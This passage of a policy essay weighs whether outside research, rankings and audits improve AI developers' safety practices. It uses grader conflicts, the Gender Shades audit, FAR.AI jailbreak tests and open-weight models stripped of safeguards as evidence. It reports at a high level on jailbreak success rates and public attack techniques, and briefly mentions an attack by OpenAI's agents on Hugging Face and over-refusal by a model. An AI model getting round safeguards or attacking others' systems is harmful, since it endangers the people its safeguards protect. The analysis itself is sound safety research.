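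Safety standards have therefore risen at the leading companies, both in writing and in their defences against misuse, while the weakest companies have improved much less. Public evidence doesn't show whether security has improved too. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this information.

### The graders' interests and influence

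The graders are funded outsiders too, and some have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third of twelve, a connection that Stelling and colleagues disclose. A member of the transparency index's team joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models do well on Gray Swan's tracker, but they also did well in FAR.AI's separate test.

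The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its founders include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, which the institute ranks highest. Its expert reviewers are volunteers who set the grades themselves, but the choice of indicators is a more direct problem. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised against developing superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

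The institute wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its two-page summary. Meta received a failing grade in 2024 and has since published a safety framework and opened a bounty scheme that covers catastrophic risks. The grade may have had little to do with these changes, because Meta had promised governments at the Seoul summit that it would publish a framework by February 2025.

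AI21 Labs is a clearer case. It scored 25 in the first transparency index, well below average. For the second, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and new disclosures supplied roughly half of AI21's points. AI21 wrote its report for the index, so there is little doubt that the index prompted these disclosures. Every company scored in both years disclosed something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 still scored 66 in 2025, but by then it had withdrawn its figures on computing and energy.

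Five members of the Frontier Model Forum placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low place but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a public ranking can lead the worst performers to improve if they care about their reputation, but it won't do much to improve the rest.

### Other explanations for the rise

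Incidents can change a company's practices faster than research does, as the attack on Hugging Face did at OpenAI. Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can rely on this, because some AI accidents could be irreversible or worldwide. That is a good argument for funding research before accidents happen, though it doesn't show that the research has worked.

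Law probably explains much of the recent improvement in written frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Governments also act without passing a law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. A company that expects a law also has reason to prepare early, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December Congress had three serious bills before it that would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

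However, law and research are not entirely separate causes, and both deserve some of the credit when legislators enact a rule that researchers designed. METR's proposal shaped the company frameworks that legislators later copied, and Wan and colleagues say the first transparency index contributed to the EU's disclosure rules.

Competition mostly works against higher standards, and has led several leading developers to weaken their promises to pause. Customers are a more promising influence. The three most transparent companies in 2025 all sold mainly to businesses. The four companies that sold mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on training data, computing and other inputs, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A bank that builds a service on another company's model has lawyers who ask where the data came from, unlike an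 individual chatbot user.

Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging careless developers more, but there is little sign of it yet. Some have instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to settle those requests and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover. Insurers that had to pay for the damage would then have a reason to send in auditors.

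Companies' own research probably accounts for most of the improvement in safeguards. FAR.AI attributes the strongest defences it tested to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of protection. The companies built those layers, though government testers and other outsiders found weaknesses in them.

The wide spread between companies also limits how much published research can explain. Grok's developers could read the same papers as Claude's, so the difference must lie mainly in what each company was willing to spend or give up. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, similarly concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities and not on industry-wide incentives. An unwilling company needs a reason to act beyond research that shows it what to do.

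### An audit with a comparison group

The best evidence that outside research can itself make companies improve comes from face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial systems, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++, that guessed whether a face was male or female. They tested the systems on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

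In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three systems again with the same photographs. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
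| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Face analysis was improving quickly, so they might have fixed the problem anyway, but the results for the two companies it didn't name make that less likely. Both had access to similar technology and could read the same paper, but the system from one of them, Amazon, still misclassified about 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women. That error rate was nearly as high as IBM's and Face++'s had been before the audit named them.

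The comparison has weaknesses. The first round didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The researchers didn't assign companies to the two groups at random. A company that knew about the photographs could have tuned its system to do well on similar ones. Gebru worked for Microsoft, so the audit of that company wasn't wholly external. Even so, the large gap between named and unnamed companies is stronger evidence than anything available for frontier AI.

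Companies named in an audit didn't always fix the problem, either. Amazon disputed the 2019 findings. In June 2020 it suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, but this was during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so public anger may have mattered more than the audit.

It's uncertain whether the same method would work for catastrophic risks. Misclassified faces are common, visible and easy to count, whereas a catastrophe may never happen even if a company is reckless. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and outside research halves that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1 without the research and 0.5 with it. An observer couldn't reliably tell from what happened whether the research had reduced the risk.

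The companies' incentives differ too. Making fewer mistakes improves a face recognition system as a product, but stronger safeguards may make a chatbot less useful, for example by causing it to refuse a biology student's legitimate question. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index meant to address this by crediting models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Buyers could then see whether a company had made its model safer or only less useful.

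Researchers could still use the design to study safeguards, even if they can't count catastrophes. FAR.AI named four developers in July, and researchers could run the same attacks on those developers' next models and on models from developers it left out. Google has since released Gemini 4, but Gray Swan tested it with different attacks, so Gray Swan's figures don't show whether Google improved after FAR.AI's report. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of FAR.AI's tests with a comparison group.

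### Findings that companies didn't use

FAR.AI's results are also the clearest evidence against the claim that research raises standards. Some of the successful attacks used techniques that anyone could find on public forums in about 15 minutes. Every weakness was to a known class of attack, and other developers already had defences against each class in their products. More research on these attacks would have made little difference, because the companies with weak safeguards had not applied what was already public.

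One of those companies was Google, which helped set up the AI Safety Fund and has a detailed safety framework. A company can therefore pay for outside research and still be slow to use it. Google almost certainly knew about the attacks, but it may have had reasons that outsiders can't see, such as accepting weaker safeguards to reduce mistaken refusals.

Developers have also left basic measurement problems unsolved. If a model has seen a test's questions during training, its score will exaggerate what it can do. Researchers have warned about this for years, but Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. All 12 companies in the framework study scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They have a better excuse for this, because Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus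 on managing frontier risks, and a precise limit might be wrong.

### Developers outside the voluntary arrangements

Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published the framework they had promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Several of these companies release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

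SaferAI tested one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

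The problem isn't confined to companies without frameworks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker. Nvidia has published a safety framework and signed the White House accord, but its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the weakest of the 24 models ranked in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026. Participants broke it in 11.4% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

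Some grading schemes are harder on open models than they need to be. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators gives companies credit for preventing customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, but no company can prevent this once the weights are public. Openness is compatible with disclosure, as IBM showed by scoring 95 with an open model. Openness can also help defenders, as it did when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents.

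Outside research can reach some of these developers. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, though xAI did not. Chinese developers are also bound by Chinese law, although its rules focus more on political content and social stability than on weapons. For open-weight models, the most useful research would be on protections that developers can apply before release, such as filtering the training data.

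An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. Stronger safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore keep an ability from people who would misuse it only until an open-weight model has it too. For GLM-5.2, the delay was a few months.
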